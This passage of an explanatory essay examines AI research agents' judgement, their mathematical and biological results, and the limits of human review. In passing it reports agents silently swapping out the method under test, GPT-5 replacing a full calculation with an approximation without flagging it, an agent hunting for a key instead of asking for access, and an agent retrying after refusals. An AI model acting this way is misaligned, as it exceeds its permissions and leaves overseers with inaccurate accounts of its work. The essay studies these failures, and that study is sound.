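| Focus | 122 | Tests a different claim, or improves a stand-in measure, and leaves the real question unanswered |
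| Anomaly awareness | 88 | Overlooks a suspicious result that should prompt a check for bugs or faulty measurements |
| Adapting | 65 | Keeps the same hypothesis or search method after results have shown what should change |
| Evidence sufficiency | 47 | Declares success or failure before the experiments justify it |
| Repetition | 4 | Repeats work whose answer is already available |

Plate 7 is a case of anomaly awareness, which is also Astra's strength. It scored 72.2% there, compared with 56.1% on planning and 54.9% on focus. An experiment that runs perfectly but answers the wrong question produces no odd number for a model to notice.

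Rules can't easily replace judgement in planning. In one case, an agent wanted to start a new measurement with 200 items in each group, although a bug had already ruined an earlier full-size run. The senior researcher wanted to try 20 first. In another, an agent wanted to train three copies of a system for 1,000 rounds each. The senior researcher wanted one full run of 8,000 rounds, because short runs could only reproduce a failure already known to come from too little training. The rule "always start small" would have led to the right plan in the first case but not in the second. The models picked the senior researcher's plan in three of ten answers to the first case and four of ten to the second.

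The counts cover only what supervisors corrected in these projects. One project, on solving equations with neural networks, accounted for 43 of the cases. None involved laboratory work. Every project started from an existing research idea, so the list doesn't cover choosing a question worth studying, which may be the hardest judgement.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR has approached the problem with tasks that have no automatic answer key, rather than by collecting agents' past mistakes. In one task from the suite that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments.

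The models were worse than people at grading the arguments. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which was relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. Published summaries disagree on this, so the finding is best treated as provisional.

Even if it is right, it needs a comparison with people doing the same task. Useful new evaluations are hard to invent, and METR's staff might also reject most of their colleagues' first proposals. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes that comparison, although "better" in that result still means closer to some human standard of a good argument.

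An earlier test fits the same pattern. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In SciPIvot's terms, the poor choice of measures is a problem of focus. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This evidence comes from one model on one open-ended research task, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

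### Four attempts to produce a paper

SciPIvot shows the model a good plan, but an agent working alone also has to come up with the plan and carry it out. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper, three of which failed. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as forming hypotheses, planning experiments and judging results, and Claude Code wrote and ran the code.

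The first was about AI players that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The idea was based on a misreading of the future work proposed in an earlier paper. The coding agent then tried to fit a complicated system into one file and produced only a skeleton. It also kept going back to an outdated version of the game software after being told to use another.

The second combined a planning method with a world model, a learned simulation of the agent's surroundings. Training got through less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the planning method, which was the point of the experiment, with a simpler standard technique. The test was also too easy to show whether the new system was better than the one it was meant to beat, because both avoided every disaster.

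The third changed how a world model learns from images. The plan used a fixed set of recorded data, but Dreamer, the existing method it built on, has to learn by acting and seeing what happens. While rebuilding Dreamer for comparison, the agent fed it rewards that were always zero, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The rebuilt version performed 95% below established results. An experienced researcher would have stopped there, because beating a broken version of Dreamer would not show that the new method worked, but the agent went on to test its hypothesis.

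The fourth attempt succeeded after an agent responded well to a failed experiment. The attempt began as a way to detect jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, by asking the model the same thing several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. The method missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. The agent in charge of revisions then proposed making the failure the subject of the paper, which counts as adapting in SciPIvot's terms. The main reason for the failure turned out to be that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, and the detector classed prompts with consistent answers as harmless.

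Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems to be first authors, accepted the paper and 47 of the 253 others submitted. The paper's one human reviewer rated it a borderline accept. Trehan and Chopra rate the experiments and writing as at least 95% AI work, but their own contributions mattered. They picked this idea because it looked feasible, noticed meaningless output that the agents had missed, and toned down the paper's claims.

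Agents caught some of the mistakes, but only after the work was done. The agent that judged the results reported that the second experiment no longer matched its original idea and that the third was not a valid test. The same agents had designed or approved those experiments beforehand.

Four attempts, mostly with one run each, are too few to show how common any of these failures is. The models date from 2025, and current models would probably handle the outdated software and the slow training much better. The misjudgements about what an experiment could show seem more persistent, since supervisors were still correcting the same kind of mistake in the SciPIvot projects.

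### What papers leave out

Trehan and Chopra trace many of the failures to missing tacit knowledge, the craft knowledge that researchers learn from colleagues and their own failed attempts and mostly don't write down. A published paper describes the final set-up that worked but rarely mentions the settings that failed, how long to wait before worrying, which intermediate results to save, or how badly a comparison system has to perform before something must be broken. Language models learn largely from text, so their training data contains many more finished studies than abandoned ones.

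In the third attempt, for example, Trehan and Chopra asked researchers whose work the idea drew on for their opinion. One replied that it was among the first things they had tried, and that in their experience this kind of training can lose the fine detail needed for control. An agent searching the literature might never have found this out. Trehan and Chopra went ahead anyway because the researchers they consulted also saw a gap in the research. The experiment broke down before it could show who was right.

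Some tacit knowledge is easy to pass on, but somebody has to know to ask for it. The author could describe the failed attempt in an email, and the biologist could tell her agent about the fire drill in one sentence. Other knowledge is harder to put into words, such as the sense of when a pilot run is too small to be worth doing. Written advice may not be enough to teach that sense. In SWE-bench Science, extra material that included expert advice didn't reliably help agents. Training might teach it instead, but that depends partly on whether anyone can score it.

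## Where have agents made discoveries with little supervision, and why there?

Agents have done their most impressive unattended work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a program can check a finished proof. They have also had some success in laboratory science when experiments tested their results.

### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that they can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

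OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a fairly full account of who did what. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. They set a new, unreleased model to work on all the ones still open and on a few other problems, some of them easier. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, so some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others looked for a breakdown.

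Nearly 100 agents then solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, proving that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), can break down. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others.

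The agents did the mathematics. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They could search a stored copy of the web, run code and message each other. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text, usually a bit shorter than a word), or 13 million per agent. They had the proof about 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

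Nobody could have read 2.7 million messages in four days, so the individual steps ran unattended. People still made the large decisions about which problems to attempt, when to concentrate on one, and when to share ideas between groups.

They may also have had a useful hint. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour suggested that problems of this kind were within reach, which is useful to know when choosing a problem for 10,000 agents.

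### An algorithm found with no human input

Anthropic's best-known result needed much less direction. It concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a row of on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which restricts three switches. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Each added switch would then multiply the work by at least some fixed factor.

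On 16 October an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes this. Its running time has an exponent of the order of

n × log log n / √(log n)

which becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. The provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) puts the effort at 14 million output tokens, with no human input. That is about as much as one of OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote on average. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement leaves out who gave the model the problem and how many other problems it tried without success, so the result can't be turned into a success rate.

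Lean's checker confirms that every step leads to the theorem as written in the file, but somebody still has to decide whether that theorem is the one in the paper. Anthropic had AI models compare its file with its paper. OpenAI's model refuted the same hypothesis on the same day. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Both companies' files also count steps on a simplified theoretical machine, whereas the papers use a model of an ordinary computer. On 6 November, Carlos Toledo, who replicated the work independently, reported checks connecting the two.

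This leaves people with much less work than checking the proof. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' statements.

The checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is useful. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that no method in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat existing algorithms on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, a number with some 1,800 digits. This doesn't matter if the question is what is possible in principle, but a company that wanted a faster scheduling program would have received a correct proof and no program it could use.

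### Proteins that mostly failed

In biology, a laboratory test can serve the same purpose as the proof checker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, describes using the company's general-purpose models to design new proteins. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins meant to stick to them. For one target, it first proposed how the target and the new protein might fit together, then wrote code to explore shapes that would allow this.

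People and other software did much of the rest. Specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates, which a protein company, Onava, made and tested. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. The targets and tests may differ, so the comparison is rough.

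A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives the number of successes for each target. The last two columns below assume that Onava tested the same number of designs against each target, about 64.

| Target | Designs that bound | Implied success rate | Designs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | 10 |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 23 |
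| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | about 37 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | about 63 |
| TrkA | 1 | 1.6% | about 190 |

A failure rate of 89% is tolerable in protein design because a failed design uses up only one test, and nobody has to know beforehand which designs will fail. A lab that needs one protein that binds IL-17A can order ten and throw away the ones that don't work. The same failure rate would be hopeless for an agent that answers customers' emails. The TrkA figure is based on a single success, so the true number of designs needed could be several times higher or lower.

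The filter tests only for binding, which is the first stage. A drug also has to be stable, safe and specific to its target. Tests for those properties cost more per candidate, so a low success rate is harder to afford.

This kind of filter also catches only the wrong answers that somebody puts through it. If the biologist retests the 14 compounds on her agent's list, she will learn which ones don't slow growth, but she won't find the compound that the agent left out because it ignored plate 7.

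### Experiments on people

Some agents have run a whole empirical study where no such test was available. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system of more than 50 agents, built by the Australian company Explore Science, produced three psychology papers from an online experiment with 288 participants.

People chose the participants' tasks: one on visual memory, one on rotating shapes in the mind, and a questionnaire on mental imagery. They obtained ethics approval, checked the settings and launched each study by hand, and two experimenters handled participants' messages. Afterwards, people picked the best versions of some figures. The agents proposed the hypotheses, calculated sample sizes, planned and coded the analysis, interpreted the results and wrote the papers. Each study took about 17 hours of running time and cost $114 in computing, plus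 about $4,500 for participants.

All three papers reported little or no relationship between the things they compared. For example, people with more vivid mental imagery weren't more influenced by what they had seen on the previous trial. Expert reviewers praised the statistics and the use of earlier research but found claims that the data didn't support. One paper treated two perfectly correlated quantities as independent. Another planned to use a threshold of 70% but used 65%. By its own calculation, that paper needed 566 participants, but all three studies shared one dataset with 277 usable participants, which makes the margins of error about 40% wider than planned.

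Wehr and colleagues reran one study five times from the planning stage and got the same broad conclusions each time. But all five reruns used the same data, so they can't show whether the finding would hold for other people. Testing that would take a new group of participants, at roughly $4,500 per group, and the agents could not have substituted anything for it during a run.

The study used models from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. It shows that agents can get from a hypothesis to a finished paper almost unaided, but it is much weaker evidence that they can make discoveries that way, because readers have to judge the papers largely by their reasoning.

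### What a trustworthy check is worth

The most likely explanation for this pattern is that a reliable check that is easy to run lets an agent discard its failed attempts. If a perfect checker tests every attempt, the agent never delivers a wrong answer, and its chance of delivering a correct one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a 1% success rate per attempt, that probability is 63% for 100 independent attempts, 95% for 300 and 99.3% for 500.

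Now suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p and f are both 1%, this comes to about 50%. In 500 attempts, about five right answers pass and about five wrong ones pass with them. Running the agent longer produces more of both and leaves the proportion unchanged. The harder the problem, the worse this gets:

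| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 99% chance, with a perfect checker | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker passes 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 92% |
| 1% | 459 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | 1% |

If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, the checker can pass only about one in 10,000 wrong answers for 99% of accepted answers to be right. Two checks that each pass 1% of wrong answers would achieve this if their mistakes were unrelated. A test the agent wrote itself is rarely independent enough, because it may contain the same misunderstanding as the answer. The share of wrong answers that pass can also grow during a run, since an agent that keeps changing its work until it passes may find errors the checker misses.

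The same check also helps train the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can grade the answers, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. If 1% of the model's attempts were correct, half of the answers rewarded by the imperfect checker above would be wrong, and training would strengthen the habits that produced them too.

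In the Navier–Stokes run, a final machine check can't have guided the 88 hours of searching, because OpenAI translated the proof into Lean only after the agents had found it. But mathematics also allows many smaller checks along the way. An agent can look for a gap in another agent's argument, or compute an example to see whether a claim fails.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

Poor vision makes some tasks harder for agents, but it doesn't explain all their failures. Agents misread images, and much laboratory work involves looking at things. Yet on the same fly videos, they improved their keypoint models far more reliably than their body trackers, and only the keypoint models had a score. In SciPIvot, most of the models did worse than chance at choosing between two written research plans, a task that involves no images.

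The length of the job is a more likely explanation, since agents in the fly study did each stage worse when they had to do all seven. The Navier–Stokes agents completed a far larger job, but thousands of them shared the work and Codex condensed the results. It probably also helped that their results could be checked. An agent can build on a result that another agent has proved without knowing how it was proved, but one that inherits a cleaned dataset needs to know what was removed and why.

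Slow or expensive feedback is part of the same explanation, because the calculation only applies if someone can make all those attempts. If each check took a month and couldn't start until the previous one finished, 459 attempts would take 38 years. Testing proteins was slower than running a proof checker, but Onava could test hundreds of designs in a batch, and the success rate was high enough that only dozens were needed.

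The effect of unwritten knowledge is harder to separate from that of checkability. A published proof normally sets out the whole argument, while a published experiment leaves out much of what went wrong. Agents working in mathematics therefore have both checkable results and fuller written knowledge, so we can't tell from their successes which matters more. The keypoint task gives better evidence. The agents' work improved when the fly researchers added an error measure and a target to an early draft of the task, although the agents had gained no unwritten knowledge.

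The budgets also differed. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, while an agent in the fly study had at most six hours for a stage. Perhaps 10,000 agents could build a good fly tracker. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, 500 attempts would produce about five good trackers, but the agents would still have to pick one out of the 500 without a score. It would be better to pay somebody to label a few hundred frames by hand, so that the agents could score their trackers.

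### Does finding a proof strategy take judgement?

One objection is that mathematicians don't spend most of their time checking steps. They also have to decide which approach might work, and no quick test settles that. Buckmaster's project shows how much this choice matters. According to Scientific American, he took up an approach devised by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and worked on it with Alpöge and Anthropic's models for about a year before the Euler breakthrough. If agents can choose an approach for themselves, they have judgement in the sense used here.

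An agent that searches widely may make a discovery even if most of its choices are bad. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function that was unproved at the time. The model tried 650 ideas, and Anthropic reports that none of them worked. The employee told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 other agents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound related to the zeta function. The employee mostly sent messages like "keep going".

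The agents then reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and proved it again from scratch. Anthropic says the model itself recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, and two of the company's mathematicians examined them. Failed ideas in mathematics use only computing time, so an agent can get by with much weaker judgement than a laboratory scientist, who would run out of money long before trying 650 wrong ideas.

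That reply works less well for the 3-SAT algorithm. If a model found it in 14 million tokens, it can't have tried nearly as wide a range of strategies as OpenAI's 10,000 agents did. Unless Anthropic ran a great many other attempts that failed, the model must have been good at choosing which strategies to try. So agents probably do have some judgement about proof strategies. They may have acquired it because training rewards strategies that lead to valid proofs, even though nothing could have scored a strategy when the model chose it.

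### Will better models bring better judgement?

If training on proofs teaches a model to choose strategies, training on other work with a clear outcome might teach it to choose experiments. There is some evidence that models are improving at tasks without an automatic score, such as designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but a design can be competent without being worth using.

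*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's 5 November assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A lack of judgement ought to become a bottleneck eventually. It may not have done so yet because Anthropic's researchers still supply the judgement, and because progress is measured by an index of benchmarks, most of which have answers to check against.

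Naam, however, finds that OpenAI's agents are falling further behind forecasts on real research tasks inside the company. Between June and October, the length of task they could complete grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. It still grew, so this is evidence that progress is slower than forecast, not that it has reached a limit.

A general-purpose model got better at biology without being specialized for it. On one test of ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, oaoage gives GPT-5.6 a score of 0.41 and GPT-6.2 a score of 0.57. The test used mutations whose effects had already been measured, so the result shows that skill carried over to a new subject, but not whether it would carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

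Judgement will probably improve first where decisions eventually have a clear outcome, such as whether an experiment replicates. A company could reward a model for research choices that turned out well months later, though it would collect far fewer examples than from mathematics, and luck would affect many of them. Other decisions may never have a clear outcome. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that coworkers may disagree about whether a job was done well even after it is finished, and predicts a growing gap between the abilities we can measure and the ones we care about. METR's Matt Putz likewise expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If judgement starts to improve quickly, the people deciding whether to leave an agent alone may therefore be slow to find out.

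## Does a human reviewer catch the agent's mistakes?

People often check an agent's work to guard against its poor judgement. They catch many mistakes that tests miss, but they also overlook many. In a controlled experiment from October 2026, people supervising a coding agent fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, and they were usually confident in the work they approved.

### The ironies of automation

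*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft long before language models. Engineers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs.

People are bad at watching for rare faults. When little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't monitor it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

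Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice by the time an emergency demands more skill than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator answering an alarm may have to act without that preparation.

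Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that a company had installed because it made better decisions than they did. The people checking can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Much of this applies to agents. A biologist who has analysed hundreds of plates herself would probably wonder why plate 7 was missing from a report. After a year of only reading agents' reports, she might not, and a student who has never done the analysis may not learn to ask such questions. As the agent improves, its reviewers get less practice at spotting its mistakes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training people.

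A plant operator may have only seconds to respond, while a biologist checking an agent's report can take all morning and rerun the code. Reacting quickly therefore matters more when an agent can delete a database than when it hands in an analysis.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

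| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so the gap between the columns overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt their accuracy compared with reading the images unaided. But even the very experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

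Language models can have a similar effect. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group did significantly worse. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but it wasn't enough to protect them.

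### What people missed in an agent's code

In the October experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden fault in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

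One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers traced how far people got with each hidden fault:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
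| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Participants did more than the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but most of those who failed never looked in the right place. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they were right than their confidence, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on the cases they got right and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed.

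Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden fault, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The 39% success rate is specific to these faults, as rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. People might check more carefully when their own project is at stake, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. But a third of the tasks contained a hidden fault, and faults in real work may be much rarer, which should make them harder to watch for.

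The earlier calculation about whether the biologist should go home assumed she would catch every error if she stayed. If she catches only 39% of the errors that get past the automatic checks, staying with the laboratory robot saves just under $1,000 of the $2,500 expected loss. Staying is still worth the $300 cost of her evening, but about $1,500 of the expected loss remains.

### Approval fatigue

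Many agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A careful reviewer can have a high acceptance rate. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept exactly those. But a person who has found nothing wrong with the last fifty requests has little reason to read the next one closely, and may have hundreds to answer in a session.

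An agent's approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. These counts cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't give a failure rate, but they suggest that a person who reads every request may still not know what they are approving.

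*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach each time, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within its limits.

Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in open-source projects over about seven months in 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

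| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had come to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely.

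That argument is weaker than it looks, since better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against the idea that the code improved. However, reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate. These reviewers were still far from approving everything, since even the latest approval rate is less than half of the 93% for permission requests.

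### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns. According to Anthropic, 32% of all interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share holds for experienced users, they do so in roughly 3% of turns. Nobody counted how many turns needed correcting, so this figure doesn't show whether they catch most of the agent's mistakes or only a few.

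The estimate that 73% of tool calls by customers' agents have a human in the loop is probably too high, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals and 67% for the most complex. Long jobs have too many steps for people to approve each one, so people check least where the agent is more likely to need judgement.

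People can intervene less without getting worse results. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic says the move away from step-by-step approval may be slower or different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Very few tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so people could undo most mistakes if they noticed them.

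*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only their output, and need to supervise them while they run. Live supervision might catch the decision to drop plate 7, but that run lasts all evening, and Bainbridge thought no one could keep watch for more than half an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that an agent's visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker basis for monitoring.

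### Do agents know when to ask for help?

If an agent could recognise its own doubtful decisions, it could ask a person about those, and nobody would need to watch the rest. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten research tasks, each running from an idea to a finished report. The agent used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that is no longer current.

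| Set-up | Questions asked in ten tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for asking the user | 0 | 0.39 |
| A tool for asking, with a description of the kinds of feedback a person can give | 1 | 0.36 |
| The same, with an instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

The agent in the first row had no tool for asking questions, so its zero means little. The agent in the second row had the tool and some encouragement to use it, but asked only one question across ten whole projects. When it lacked something essential, it tended to make an assumption and carry on.

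When the agent had to ask before every action, 71% of its questions were requests for an assessment of its work, 25% were for guidance (such as which of several options the user preferred), and only 4% were for a correction.

The falling scores don't show that asking for help makes research worse, because no person answered the agent's questions. Each question got an automatic message telling the agent to continue, so the agent was interrupted without being helped. Testing how good answers affect the research would require repeating the experiment with a scientist answering the questions.

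Stronger agents do ask for help in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for missing passwords or access. Asking for access would have saved PocketOS's database, but the agent there looked for a key instead.

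Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping to ask at the right moments. Asking more often on hard tasks is a good sign, but an agent can do so and still not ask about the decision that matters. An agent's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to when it should ask, because it often doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Where human review works

Human reviewers have caught many mistakes after every automatic check had passed, as software maintainers did with agents' patches. Researchers with an assistant were also better than most models at spotting a poor research plan.

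Emami and colleagues describe two more cases. A complexity theorist working with Gemini 3 Pro corrected a false assumption in one of its lemmas and pointed out earlier work it had missed. A physicist working with GPT-5 noticed that it had replaced a full calculation with a rough approximation without flagging the change. These are published accounts of successful collaborations, so they don't show how often experts miss such mistakes.

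The reviewers in these cases were better placed to catch mistakes than somebody clicking "approve" to let a command run. They knew the field, could examine the work at length, and were judging whether it was right. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

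People can also use knowledge that nobody would have put on a checklist, such as the biologist's memory of a fire drill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's tradition, argues that variation in how people work is indispensable, though engineers often treat it as something to eliminate.

Doctors don't always copy what a chatbot gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong suggestion.

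Some ways of organising review do seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. The control group saw only this advice. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

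The traffic light could also do harm. Different companies' models often make the same mistake, and a green light on a shared mistake would give a physician another reason to accept it. The trial tested both additions together, so we can't tell which one helped.

Feedback on past reviews may help as well. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, more of their checks exposed the fault and they were better at recognising it, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement.

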